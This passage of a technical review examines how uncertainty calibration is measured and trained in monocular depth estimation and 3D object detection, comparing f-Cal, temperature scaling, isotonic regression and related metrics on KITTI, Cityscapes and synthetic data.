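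A well-calibrated model can have a poor AUSE. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated data with the same Gaussian noise everywhere and scored the true distribution. Its AUSE was 0.592, close to the roughly 0.57 expected from a random order, because a constant σ cannot rank the cases. A trained model had a slightly better AUSE of 0.571, even though its calibration error was about ten times as large. When the noise varied with the input, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.231. Even a correct σ cannot bring AUSE to zero, because a case with a large σ can still have a small error by chance.

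*Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) points out that a more accurate model can have a lower sparsification error even if its uncertainty correlates no better with its errors. Dividing by $E(0)$, as in the formula above, removes the effect of overall error size.

The choice of error measure can also distort the ranking. Many depth papers use the error relative to the true depth. A σ of 0.5 m is 10% of the depth at 5 m, while a σ of 2 m is 4% of the depth at 50 m. Ordering pixels by σ in metres removes the distant pixel first, although the nearby one has the larger expected relative error.

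### How matching selects the errors

Depth error can be measured at every labelled pixel, but a detected box must be matched to a labelled object before its error can be measured. Evaluators usually accept a match if the boxes overlap enough or their centres are close. In their review, Feng and colleagues calculate the box NLL only for detections with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7, where IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Beemelmanns and colleagues accept centres up to 2 m apart and calculate the miscalibration area from matched boxes only.

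This rule discards the largest errors. Suppose a detector's distance errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and the evaluator accepts errors of up to 2 m. About 18% of the detections fail to match, and the errors of the matched detections have a standard deviation of only 1.02 m. A detector that correctly predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 m therefore has $m = 0.47$ and looks underconfident, while one that predicts 1.02 m appears to have the right scale.

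An overlap threshold is stricter, in pixels, for small objects. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways, an IoU threshold of 0.7 allows a shift of up to 17.6% of its width, which is 17.6 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide and 3.5 pixels for one 20 pixels wide. The evaluation therefore excludes many moderate pixel errors on distant cars and pedestrians, where a good σ would be especially useful.

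Matching also complicates comparisons between detectors. A missed pedestrian contributes no residual, so a detector that finds only the easy objects is evaluated only on those. It would reduce this problem to compare calibration on the objects that all the detectors matched and report how many objects each one missed.

### Scores that include detection

Mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, averages precision over recall levels, object classes and often several IoU thresholds. It does not depend on the predicted σ, so two detectors with the same mean boxes but very different covariances have the same mAP, as Feng and colleagues note in their review.

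The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) tests the class confidence. It sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar s_b$ in each bin with the precision $\pi_b$, the share of detections that match an object:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|\bar s_b-\pi_b|,$$

where $w_b$ is the bin's share of all detections. If 100 detections have an average confidence of 0.8 and 70 of them match, the gap is 0.1.

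The localisation-aware version, LaECE, multiplies precision by the average quality of the matched boxes. Quality is usually the IoU, but Beemelmanns and colleagues use $1-d/2$ for a centre distance of $d$ metres, up to 2 m. If the 70 matched boxes are 0.5 m off on average, their average quality is 0.75, and the gap becomes $|0.8-0.7\times0.75| = 0.275$. A detector whose confidence equals its precision in every bin therefore has a non-zero LaECE unless its matched boxes are perfect.

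Neither measure uses σ, so doubling every stated box uncertainty would not change either score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that many noisy, low-confidence detections can distort LaECE, a problem for detectors that keep many boxes per image. It also describes a variant, LaECE0, that sets the IoU threshold to zero so that poorly placed, low-confidence boxes still count as matches.

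*Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score that does include the box uncertainty, called probability-based detection quality (PDQ). PDQ treats the positions of two opposite corners of the box as Gaussian, which gives every pixel a probability $P$ of lying inside the box. Computing the score then takes four steps.

1. Average $-\log P$ over the object's pixels. Add the sum of $-\log(1-P)$ over the detection's pixels outside the true box, divided by the number of object pixels.
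2. Convert this total loss $L$ into a spatial quality $Q_S = e^{-L}$.
3. Multiply $Q_S$ by the probability stated for the true class and take the square root. This is the score for one pair of detection and object.
4. Match detections to objects so that the total score is as high as possible, without an IoU threshold.

The overall score, in the form given by *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), is

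$$\mathrm{PDQ} = \frac{N_{TP}}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}\times\text{average pair score},$$

where the counts are matched detections, false detections and missed objects. With a spatial loss of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.9, the pair score is 0.86. Eight such pairs, one false detection and one missed object give a PDQ of 0.69. Ten more false detections would lower it to 0.34 without any change in σ.

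PDQ penalises overconfidence because a misplaced edge with a tiny σ gives some of the object's pixels a probability near zero. It also penalises an inflated σ, which lowers the probability inside the box and raises it outside. But PDQ is not a proper score, as Feng and colleagues report in their review, so the correct distribution does not always get the best expected score. PDQ also applies only to boxes in 2D images.

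Bhatt and colleagues modify mAP and PDQ to test consistency. Their mean Mahalanobis average precision (mMAP) replaces the IoU threshold with a region around the predicted box that should contain the true box with a stated probability. For independent edges, a detection counts as correct if its four squared residuals add up to less than the chi-squared quantile for that probability. The score averages over eight probabilities from 70% to 99.9%. Their version of PDQ replaces the spatial quality with $e^{-M/10}$, where $M$ is the sum of the four squared residuals.

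Inflating σ raises both scores. For independent Gaussian errors on the four edges, the table gives the share of detected objects that pass mMAP's thresholds, averaged over the eight levels, and the average modified spatial quality.

| Stated σ / actual σ | Share passing the mMAP thresholds | Modified spatial quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 0.91 |
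| 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

With a large enough σ, even a badly misplaced box passes, so Bhatt and colleagues recommend reading both scores alongside calibration measures.

### Measures that expose each failure

The table compares four failures. The first two are the overconfident camera and the mixture of 1 m and 3 m errors with one stated σ. The third is the occluded and visible cars whose errors cancel, with variance factors of 1.2 and 0.8. In the fourth, a network predicts the overall distribution of distances for every car, with a σ of 10 m, although errors of 1 m are achievable. The excess NLL is relative to the correct distribution, except in the last row, where it is relative to the calibrated network with errors of 1 m.

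| Failure | $m$ | Miscalibration area | Excess NLL | Measure that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | 4.00 | 0.205 | 0.81 | $m$ |
| Wrong shape | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Coverage at several levels |
| Wrong groups | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.01 | $m$ within each group |
| Uninformative spread | 1.00 | 0 | 2.30 | Average σ and NLL, against another network |

All four affect the NLL, but its value doesn't show which one is present, and on real data its lowest possible value is unknown. The most direct check for a wrong scale is $m$, but a few huge residuals can dominate it, so coverage is a useful second check. If $m$ is close to 1, coverage at several levels can reveal a wrong shape. One level is not enough, because the mixture's 95% interval has the right coverage but its 50% interval does not.

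Finding miscalibrated groups requires checking $m$ separately on groups chosen in advance, such as occluded cars. With 500 independent residuals in each group, the standard error of $m$ is about 0.06, so values of 1.2 and 0.8 would both be clearly different from 1.

Detecting an uninformative spread requires comparing the network with another network or with a constant σ fitted to held-out errors. If the network's σ varies but its NLL is no better than the constant's, the variation is not helping. A sparsification curve can also help show whether σ ranks the errors, but a flat curve is a fault only if some cases are noisier than others. The errors within groups can show whether they are.

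## Results on synthetic images and depth estimation

Real image datasets rarely record how noisy their labels are, so Bhatt and colleagues first tested f-Cal on synthetic images whose label noise they set themselves. They then trained a depth network on KITTI, where a single image has thousands of labelled pixels.

### Tracking a disc with known label noise

Each image in the synthetic dataset, Bokeh, shows a red disc among discs of other colours, some of which cover part of it. A small convolutional network predicts the two coordinates of the red disc's centre and a σ for each. Bhatt and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the labels, with the same standard deviation for every image in one version of the dataset. In the other version, the standard deviation is larger when other discs lie close to the red one or cover it, much as occlusion makes a real box edge harder to label.

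The baselines include GP-Beta, Song and colleagues' method, which uses a Gaussian process to correct each predicted distribution after training. Bhatt and colleagues also tried Cui and colleagues' MMD loss, but it did not converge even on this simple task. The table gives both ECE scores multiplied by 100, with the spread for ECE(q).

| Method | Constant noise: ECE(z) | ECE(q) | NLL | Input-dependent noise: ECE(z) | ECE(q) | NLL |
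|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.6 | 85.4 ± 10.9 | −1.31 | 1.73 | 91.8 ± 2.4 | −1.60 |
| Calibration loss | 1.3 | 72.0 ± 23.2 | −1.36 | 1.13 | 76.1 ± 1.3 | −1.68 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.7 | 12.8 ± 9.8 | −1.38 | 0.82 | 9.22 ± 2.4 | −1.70 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.9 | 90.9 ± 4.9 | −1.31 | 2.05 | 93.8 ± 1.2 | −1.57 |
| GP-Beta | 1.8 | 83.7 ± 14.7 | −1.31 | 2.21 | 93.5 ± 2.1 | −1.54 |
| f-Cal, KL | 0.5 | 6.8 ± 0.7 | −1.43 | 0.56 | 9.21 ± 1.4 | −1.76 |
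| f-Cal, Wasserstein | 0.6 | 3.7 ± 0.2 | −1.45 | 0.79 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | −1.75 |

With constant noise, both versions of f-Cal had a lower average ECE(q) than temperature scaling, whose results also varied a lot. With input-dependent noise, which is closer to real perception, temperature scaling and the KL version tied, and the Wasserstein version was better by less than the spread in results. All methods predicted the centres about equally accurately. On this version of Bokeh, f-Cal's main advantage was that it didn't need the held-out labels that temperature scaling did.

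The NLL-trained network's ECE(q) of 91.8 makes its miscalibration look worse than it is, because the sums of squares exaggerate errors in scale. If the network's σ were too small by the same factor everywhere, and each sum contained 75 residuals, this score would correspond to an $m$ of about 2 and a σ about 30% too small. Correcting such an error would lower the NLL by about 0.15, and f-Cal-KL lowered it by 0.16. Most of f-Cal's gain therefore looks like a correction of the overall scale, which can also be made by multiplying every σ by a single factor.

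The result for isotonic regression is odd, because the method corrects every quantile on average and should have fixed a wrong scale. The score may partly reflect a conversion step, since ECE(q) needs standardised residuals and a non-Gaussian distribution must be converted to produce them. (The main results table of *f-Cal* lists 9.38 for isotonic regression, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

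Unlike real datasets, Bokeh also makes it possible to compare each predicted σ with the noise used for that image. The scores in the table pool the residuals instead, so they don't show whether the network learned which images are noisy.

### Depth estimation on KITTI

For depth, Bhatt and colleagues added a decoder for σ to BTS, a network that predicts depth from a single image. They trained it on about 26,000 KITTI images, tested it on 697 others with depths of up to 80 m, and ran every experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the averages and standard deviations from their appendix. SILog is an error measure based on the logarithm of depth, and lower is better in every row.

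| Measure | NLL | Calibration loss | Temperature scaling | f-Cal, KL | f-Cal, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILog | 9.213 ± 0.092 | 9.604 ± 0.165 | 9.213 ± 0.092 | 9.679 ± 0.091 | 9.509 ± 0.098 |
| RMSE (m) | 2.850 ± 0.035 | 2.918 ± 0.015 | 2.850 ± 0.035 | 2.911 ± 0.293 | 3.202 ± 0.247 |
| ECE(z) × 100 | 2.39 ± 0.22 | 1.71 ± 0.41 | 2.36 ± 0.21 | 0.074 ± 0.021 | 0.156 ± 0.044 |
| ECE(q) × 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 22.5 ± 13.7 | 67.9 ± 9.6 |
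| Test NLL | 3.403 ± 0.258 | 2.878 ± 0.262 | 3.362 ± 0.221 | 2.004 ± 0.143 | 2.157 ± 0.159 |

The main table in *f-Cal* gives the NLL-trained network an NLL of 2.403, but the appendix gives 3.403. The lower value would shrink f-Cal-KL's improvement from 1.4 to 0.4. The appendix value is more plausible because the NLL after temperature scaling was 3.362, and a factor chosen to lower the NLL is unlikely to have raised it by almost 1.

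f-Cal-KL reduced ECE(z) by a factor of about 32, while temperature scaling changed it very little. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the failure of temperature scaling to the complexity of the task and the size of the dataset, but the scores suggest a more specific cause. If the fitted factor brought $m$ to about 1 on the test images, an NLL of 3.362 implies a typical σ of about 7 m, or 17 m if the score leaves out the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$. Both are far above the RMSE of 2.85 m. A few pixels with a tiny σ and a large error would explain this, and scaling would then leave most of the others underconfident.

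The NLL-trained network also scored worse than it would have with a constant σ equal to its RMSE, which would give an NLL of roughly 2.5 with the constant term and 1.5 without it. f-Cal-KL's 2.004 beats the constant σ only if the reported scores include that term. f-Cal improved on a very poor starting point, but it is less certain that its σ was informative about individual pixels.

### Correlated errors within an image

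ECE(q) remained large even with f-Cal, at 22.5 for the KL version and 67.9 for the Wasserstein version. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to dependence between nearby pixels. A sum of squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution only if the residuals are independent, and errors at neighbouring pixels usually have a common cause, such as a misjudged distance to a wall.

Two pixels are enough to see the effect. If their residuals are independent and standard normal, $q = z_1^2+z_2^2$ has mean 2 and variance 4. If both pixels always have the same residual, $q = 2z_1^2$, which still has mean 2 but has variance 8. More generally, the squares of two jointly Gaussian residuals with correlation $\rho$ have a covariance of $2\rho^2$. A sum of $K$ squares contains $K$ variances of 2 and $K(K-1)$ such covariances, so

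$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = 2K\big[1+(K-1)\rho^2\big].$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Mean of $q$, $K = 75$ | Variance of $q$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 261 | 16.2 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 1,149 | 33.9 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2,925 | 54.1 |

Each pixel in this example is perfectly calibrated, but if a shared error causes a correlation of 0.3, only a little over half of the sums fall in the range that should contain 90% of them.

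A correlation of 0.3 would multiply the variance of a sum by 7.7 if all 75 pixels came from one image, but would raise it by only about 1% if they came at random from all 697 test images. Bhatt and colleagues do not say how they formed the sums for the test scores, so it is unclear how much correlation contributed to the KITTI result.

A simple error in scale could produce a similar result. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian and σ is 20% too small everywhere, then with 1,000 bins and $K = 75$, ECE(q) × 100 is about 21 and ECE(z) × 100 is only about 0.04. f-Cal-KL's scores of 22.5 and 0.074 are therefore consistent with moderate overconfidence on new images. Reporting $m$ on the test images would help distinguish the two explanations.

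Correlation matters in practice whatever its part in these scores, because mapping software combines many pixels. Barbas Laina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalix*, a system that tracks a camera while mapping its surroundings, observe that depth networks often get the scale of a whole image wrong. They model the true depths as $s\,\mathbf d$, where $\mathbf d$ is the predicted depth map and $s$ is one unknown factor per image with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The covariance of the depths is then

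$$\Sigma = \sigma_s^2\,\mathbf d\,\mathbf d^\top + s^2\,\Sigma_d,$$

where $\Sigma_d$ contains the independent noise of each pixel. The first term links every pixel to every other, however far apart they are in the image.

For a wall 10 m away, a scale uncertainty of 5% and independent pixel noise of 0.5 m give each pixel a total standard deviation of 0.71 m. All pixels share the scale error, which accounts for half of the variance, so any two pixels have a correlation of 0.5. A program that averaged 10,000 of these pixels and treated them as independent would report an error of 7 mm. The actual error would be about 0.5 m, because averaging does not reduce the shared part. A map built from a network's depth estimates can therefore be extremely overconfident even when the network is calibrated at every pixel.

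Barbas Laina and colleagues train both kinds of uncertainty on top of Metric3D v2, a large pretrained depth model, using the NLL of the whole depth map. They use a matrix identity to avoid inverting a matrix with one row per pixel. *Single Image Depth Prediction Made Better* (2023) takes a more flexible approach and learns a low-rank approximation of the covariance between all pixels. Both losses constrain the pixels of an image jointly but don't match any batch statistics. f-Cal instead pools residuals from a batch, but it outputs a separate σ for each pixel and can't represent how the pixels' errors are related.

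### The cost in accuracy

f-Cal made the predicted depths slightly worse. SILog rose by 5% with the KL version and by 3% with the Wasserstein version, in both cases by several times the spread between seeds. RMSE rose by 2% and 12%, but it varied so much between seeds that the smaller increase could be chance.

The weight λ controls this trade-off. Bhatt and colleagues trained depth networks with different values of λ and plotted SILog against ECE for the NLL, the calibration loss and f-Cal. All three showed the trade-off, and at similar accuracy f-Cal had the lowest ECE. For the results in the table, they chose the λ that best balanced SILog and ECE for each method. Choosing λ fairly requires labelled images outside the training set, so f-Cal still needs some held-out data.

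They suspect that the trade-off on KITTI comes from assuming the wrong family of distributions. To test this, they returned to Bokeh and drew the label noise from a Gamma distribution, which is skewed, while the network still predicted a Gaussian. The Gamma distribution approaches a Gaussian as its shape parameter $k$ grows. The calibrated network was clearly less accurate than an ordinary one when $k$ was small, but almost as accurate when $k$ was large.

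f-Cal's formulas make this result understandable. Even if the network predicts the mean and variance of Gamma noise exactly, the squared residuals have a variance of $v = 2+6/k$ instead of 2. That is 8 for $k = 1$ and 2.06 for $k = 100$. The batch term is therefore not satisfied by the correct mean and variance, and the network can reduce it by moving the predicted mean.

The experiment shows that a wrong noise family can reduce accuracy, but not that it did so on KITTI. The results for the calibration loss give reason for doubt. This loss compares σ² with the squared error and has no target for the shape of the error distribution, yet its SILog of 9.604 and RMSE of 2.918 m are close to those of f-Cal-KL. Any extra term that depends on the predicted mean can pull the mean away from the value that minimizes the task loss. Depth errors may well be far from Gaussian, and heavy tails would fit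 the failure of temperature scaling. A direct test would train f-Cal on KITTI with another family, such as the Laplace distribution, and check whether the drop in accuracy shrinks.

### Evaluations of newer depth models

Since 2021, many depth estimation systems have begun to build on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge image collections. Several recent studies examine uncertainty in depth estimation. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, compared 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI. Most came from self-supervised networks, which learn depth by reconstructing one view of a scene from another, but three systems, including Metric3D v2, were trained on depth labels. Deng and colleagues included two single-image models, Marigold and UniDepth v2, in their audit of 3D reconstruction networks. *A Critical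 Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* fine-tuned the foundation model Depth Anything V2 with five uncertainty methods. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, estimated uncertainty from how much the predicted depth of a place changes as a camera moves.

| Evaluation | Model | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Huang | 17 uncertainty estimates | KITTI | Typical error relative to σ (1 is correct) | 0.6 to 6 |
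| Deng and colleagues | Marigold | 13 datasets | Coverage of nominal 90% interval | 17% to 41% |
| Deng and colleagues | UniDepth v2 | 10 datasets with depths in metres | Stated error relative to actual error | 3 to 34 |
| *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* | Depth Anything V2 with NLL | NYUv2 | Inaccurate pixels flagged as uncertain | 83% to 91% |
| Sudhakar and colleagues | Depth networks on video | 100 ScanNet sequences | ECE relative to an ensemble | 24% to 28% lower |

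The first three rows show that modern depth models can be badly miscalibrated in either direction. Marigold, a generative model, measures its uncertainty as the disagreement between ten sampled depth maps, which is far smaller than the actual error. UniDepth v2 predicts the size of its error directly and greatly overstates it. Calibration evidently depends heavily on how a model derives its uncertainty.

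The high score for Depth Anything V2 doesn't contradict this, because the score measures only ranking. *A Critical Synthesis* counts a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. By this standard, training with the NLL was usually the best of the five methods. It also added almost no running time, whereas Monte Carlo dropout took about ten times as long. On the aerial images of the UseGeo dataset, however, the smallest NLL-trained network flagged only 24% of the inaccurate pixels as uncertain. Sudhakar and colleagues' percentages are relative to an ensemble, so they don't by themselves show how close the method came to calibration.

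Kim and Huang offer the closest comparison with f-Cal's KITTI results. They divide each pixel's absolute error by its σ, take the median, and scale it so that a correct Gaussian gives a ratio of 1. MonoProb, a self-supervised network, had a ratio of 1.94 overall and more than 3 at the nearest depths. Multiplying every σ by 2.15, a factor fitted to laser measurements from separate drives, brought the overall ratio to 0.90. A factor of about 2.0, obtained from stereo image pairs without depth labels, brought it to 0.96.

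A single factor corrected the overall scale here, although it had failed for BTS. One likely reason is the use of the median, which a few huge residuals barely affect. But the factor did not correct the relative sizes of the uncertainties. Where MonoProb's σ was ten times larger, the error was only 5.5 times larger, so the most confident pixels remained the most overconfident.

Kim and Huang corrected this by retraining σ to predict how far the network's depth differs from that of a second network with another architecture. They sorted the pixels into 20 groups by σ and averaged each group's deviation from a ratio of 1. The average was 0.30 with the laser-fitted factor alone and 0.08 with the retrained σ and a new stereo factor. The retraining used an ordinary Gaussian NLL at each pixel, so a per-example loss improved calibration across uncertainty levels when it had a useful substitute for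 the error. It did not give σ the right scale, because the two networks agreed with each other more than either agreed with the laser measurements.

These ratios may make the networks look better than they are. As is usual for self-supervised depth, Kim and Huang rescale every predicted depth map so that its median matches that of the labels. This removes much of the shared scale error that *Scalix* models, but a robot has no labels to rescale its predictions with.

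None of these evaluations trained a network with f-Cal, so they can't show how it would perform on current models. But Deng and colleagues did test whether per-example training is itself the obstacle. The networks in their main audit learn a confidence $C$ for each pixel by minimising

$$C\,e - \alpha\log C,$$

where $e$ is the pixel's error and $\alpha$ is a constant. For a group of pixels that share one confidence, the loss is lowest when $\alpha/C$ equals their mean error, so $\alpha/C$ serves as the stated uncertainty.

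Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output on top of DUSt3R, one of these networks, and left the rest unchanged. The new output became calibrated on the training images but was overconfident on held-out ones. Two related networks showed a similar gap without retraining. On scenes from their training sets, the error was 1.38 times the predicted uncertainty for MonST3R and 0.98 times for St4RTrack. On unseen scenes from the same datasets, the ratios were 2.34 and 6.05. The per-example loss had brought the predicted uncertainty close to the error on the training scenes, and a batch-level loss computed on those scenes would have used the same small errors.

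## Results on object detection

Feng and colleagues compared their calibration loss with temperature scaling and isotonic regression on a LiDAR detector. Bhatt and colleagues later tested f-Cal on camera images, some from the same dataset, KITTI. They also varied how much of the network they trained with the ordinary NLL, which is directly relevant to whether the form of the loss causes overconfidence.

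### A LiDAR detector on KITTI

Feng and colleagues used a version of PIXOR, a detector that finds cars in a bird's-eye view of the laser points. They trained it on about half of KITTI's labelled scenes, fitted the corrections on a quarter and measured the ECE on the remaining quarter. The average in the last row covers the class score and the six box variables.

| Output | Uncalibrated | Calibration loss | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Calibration loss and temperature scaling | Calibration loss and isotonic regression |
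|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| cos θ | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| sin θ | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Sideways position | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Forward position | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Width | 0.286 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
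| Length | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.159 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

The calibration loss alone helped least, and isotonic regression helped most. Feng and colleagues attribute isotonic regression's success to a large enough recalibration set.

The width row suggests that the calibration loss did more than change the scale of σ. Temperature scaling left an error of 0.126 on the original detector but only 0.018 on the one trained with the calibration loss. Because temperature scaling multiplies σ by a single factor, it cannot correct a bias or a non-Gaussian shape. The original width errors probably had one of these problems, and the calibration loss probably removed most of it. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.007 on the original detector without retraining.

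The uncalibrated baseline may also look worse than necessary, because the calibration error of the forward position tended to rise after epoch 65 even as accuracy improved. If the baseline is the network from the end of training, an earlier checkpoint would have been better calibrated but less accurate.

The calibration loss improved detection at every level of difficulty. Average precision rose from 87.5% to 90.9% on easy cars and from 75.4% to 79.1% on hard ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the loss acts as a regulariser on the variances. They report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to chance.

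All these scores treat the box variables one at a time, and Feng and colleagues found that this can miss dependence between them. For cars straight ahead, the errors in forward position and length had a correlation of 0.62, because the laser measures the near end of the car well and the far end badly. Suppose a network correctly predicts standard deviations of 0.2 m for the centre and 0.4 m for the length. Assuming independence gives each end of the car a standard deviation of 0.28 m, but with a correlation of 0.62 the actual values are 0.17 m for the near end and 0.36 m for the far end. The stated uncertainty for the far end is then too small, even though every variable is calibrated.

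### f-Cal on KITTI and Cityscapes

Bhatt and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes image regions and then classifies and refines them, with ResNet-101 as its feature extractor. They divided KITTI's 7,481 labelled images into 4,500 for training, 500 for validation and 2,481 for testing. For Cityscapes, the split was 2,500, 475 and 500. They used the validation images for temperature scaling, which they applied to a network in which they had used the NLL to train only the variance output. Training with f-Cal and the calibration loss also started from this network's weights.

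The table gives the results from their appendix. Higher is better for mAP, mMAP and PDQ, and lower is better for the other columns.

| Dataset | Method | mAP | mMAP | PDQ | NLL | ECE(z) × 100 | ECE(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | NLL, variance output only | 54.5 | 76.8 | 0.601 | 1.022 | 0.304 | 0.054 |
| | NLL, whole network | 51.8 | 35.1 | 0.443 | 0.932 | 0.345 | 0.933 |
| | Calibration loss | 50.4 | 49.2 | 0.449 | 0.773 | 0.233 | 0.826 |
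| | Temperature scaling | 54.5 | 77.4 | 0.608 | 1.021 | 0.315 | 0.041 |
| | f-Cal, KL | 51.9 | 70.5 | 0.535 | 0.846 | 0.162 | 0.039 |
| | f-Cal, Wasserstein | 48.0 | 73.5 | 0.565 | 0.914 | 0.115 | 0.007 |
| Cityscapes | NLL, variance output only | 38.3 | 49.4 | 0.454 | 1.069 | 0.224 | 0.035 |
| | NLL, whole network | 36.2 | 23.8 | 0.361 | 1.029 | 0.146 | 0.599 |
| | Calibration loss | 39.2 | 42.3 | 0.424 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.097 |
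| | Temperature scaling | 38.3 | 49.0 | 0.452 | 1.065 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| | f-Cal, KL | 38.5 | 44.0 | 0.442 | 0.929 | 0.126 | 0.017 |
| | f-Cal, Wasserstein | 37.2 | 46.2 | 0.442 | 1.007 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

The main table in *f-Cal* lists an ECE(z) of 2.33 for the calibration loss on KITTI, but the appendix value implies 0.233. The decimal point in the main table is probably misplaced. A value of 2.33 would make the Wasserstein version look 20 times better than the calibration loss on this measure, instead of twice as good.

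The Wasserstein version has the lowest ECE(q) on both datasets. On KITTI it reached 0.007, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling, and the KL version was nearly equal to temperature scaling. Unlike the depth results, these figures are reported without spreads or repeated seeds. In the depth experiment, the ECE(q) of the KL version had a standard deviation of 0.137 between seeds, so small differences in the detection table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

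The comparison omits isotonic regression because, according to Bhatt and colleagues, it did not scale to large, real-world tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the LiDAR experiment, where isotonic regression worked on KITTI boxes and was the best of the three methods. The comparison may therefore lack f-Cal's strongest competitor.

### The cost in detection accuracy

On KITTI, mAP fell from 54.5 to 48.0 with the Wasserstein version. Nearly all of the drop came from less precise boxes rather than missed objects. Average precision hardly changed at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (78.5 to 77.8), but fell from 62.9 to 53.1 at 0.75. This is consistent with the batch term moving the predicted edges, since the network can satisfy that term by changing μ as well as σ.

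Some of the drop may come from retraining the boxes rather than from the batch term. The two rows that leave the original boxes untouched have the best mAP on KITTI, and every method that retrained the boxes lost accuracy. Compared with the NLL on the whole network, the KL version was about equal on KITTI (51.9 against 51.8) and 2.3 points better on Cityscapes. The Wasserstein version was 3.7 points worse on KITTI and one point better on Cityscapes.

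The calibration loss had opposite effects on accuracy in the two groups' KITTI experiments. It raised average precision by about 3.5 points for the LiDAR detector and lowered mAP by 4 points for the camera-based one. On Cityscapes, it gave the highest mAP. The two groups used different detectors, training procedures and accuracy measures, so neither result shows how the loss would affect another detector.

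### Consistency and likelihood

Temperature scaling has the highest mMAP and PDQ on KITTI. On Cityscapes, the same network without the scaling is marginally ahead. A large σ raises both scores, and Bhatt and colleagues describe several of the baselines as consistent only because their uncertainties are inflated. f-Cal's lower scores therefore don't show that it is worse calibrated.

The NLL ranks the losses differently again. The calibration loss has the best value on KITTI, 0.773, although its ECE(q) of 0.826 is one of the worst. The appendix lists squared Wasserstein distances between the residuals and a standard normal distribution. For a Gaussian fit centred on zero, this distance is $(s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The calibration loss has a distance of 0.151 on KITTI, so $s \approx 1.39$ and $m \approx 1.9$. The KL divergence in the same table, 0.088,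 matches this value of $s$. These residuals are too large, but the NLL also has a term that falls as σ shrinks, and the formula for the average NLL implies that the network's typical σ was only about half that of the network with the best mAP.

The same calculation gives $m \approx 2.2$ on KITTI and 1.8 on Cityscapes when the whole network was trained with the NLL. Multiplying each network's variances by its $m$ would lower its NLL by $(m-1-\log m)/2$, if the reported values are averages per box coordinate.

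| Dataset | Network | NLL reported | NLL expected after scaling | Best f-Cal NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | NLL, whole network | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | Calibration loss | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Cityscapes | NLL, whole network | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| | Calibration loss | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

These are predictions, since Bhatt and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to either network. They also depend on the held-out images giving the right factor. But they suggest that the experiment tested temperature scaling where it had the least to correct. Each network also detects a somewhat different set of objects, so the NLL values may not refer to the same boxes.

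### Rare large errors

The network with a separately trained variance output already had nearly the right overall scale. Its Wasserstein distance for the residuals on KITTI was 0.005, which puts $s$ within about 7% of 1. This explains why temperature scaling changed so little, but not what f-Cal improved.

The distances for the sums of squared residuals suggest that the residuals have heavy tails. If each sum contains 75 residuals, as in the published code, a 7% error in σ would add only about 120 to the squared distance on KITTI, but the reported distance was 1,184. The rest must come from sums that vary too much, which happens when a few residuals are very large. Temperature scaling lowered the distance to 743, and the Wasserstein version of f-Cal lowered it to 78.

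So f-Cal improves on these two baselines mainly in the rare large residuals, which its condition on $z^4$ penalises. A single factor cannot account for them without making the other boxes underconfident. The network can reduce the penalty by predicting a larger σ for difficult boxes or by moving their edges. The NLL improved from 1.022 to 0.914, so the network did more than widen σ everywhere. But the Wasserstein version was trained on the same distance used to score it. A fairer test would use a score that it did not optimise, such as coverage at several levels, measured separately for occluded and visible cars.

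ECE(z) can fail to reflect the difference between the networks. On Cityscapes it is better for the NLL on the whole network (0.146) than for the NLL on the variance output alone (0.224), although the first has $m \approx 1.8$ and the second has nearly the right scale.

### Training the whole network or only the variance output

The most useful comparison for explaining overconfidence is between the two versions trained with the NLL. On both datasets, training every layer with the NLL gave an ECE(q) about 17 times as high as training only the variance output and freezing the rest of the detector (0.933 against 0.054 on KITTI).

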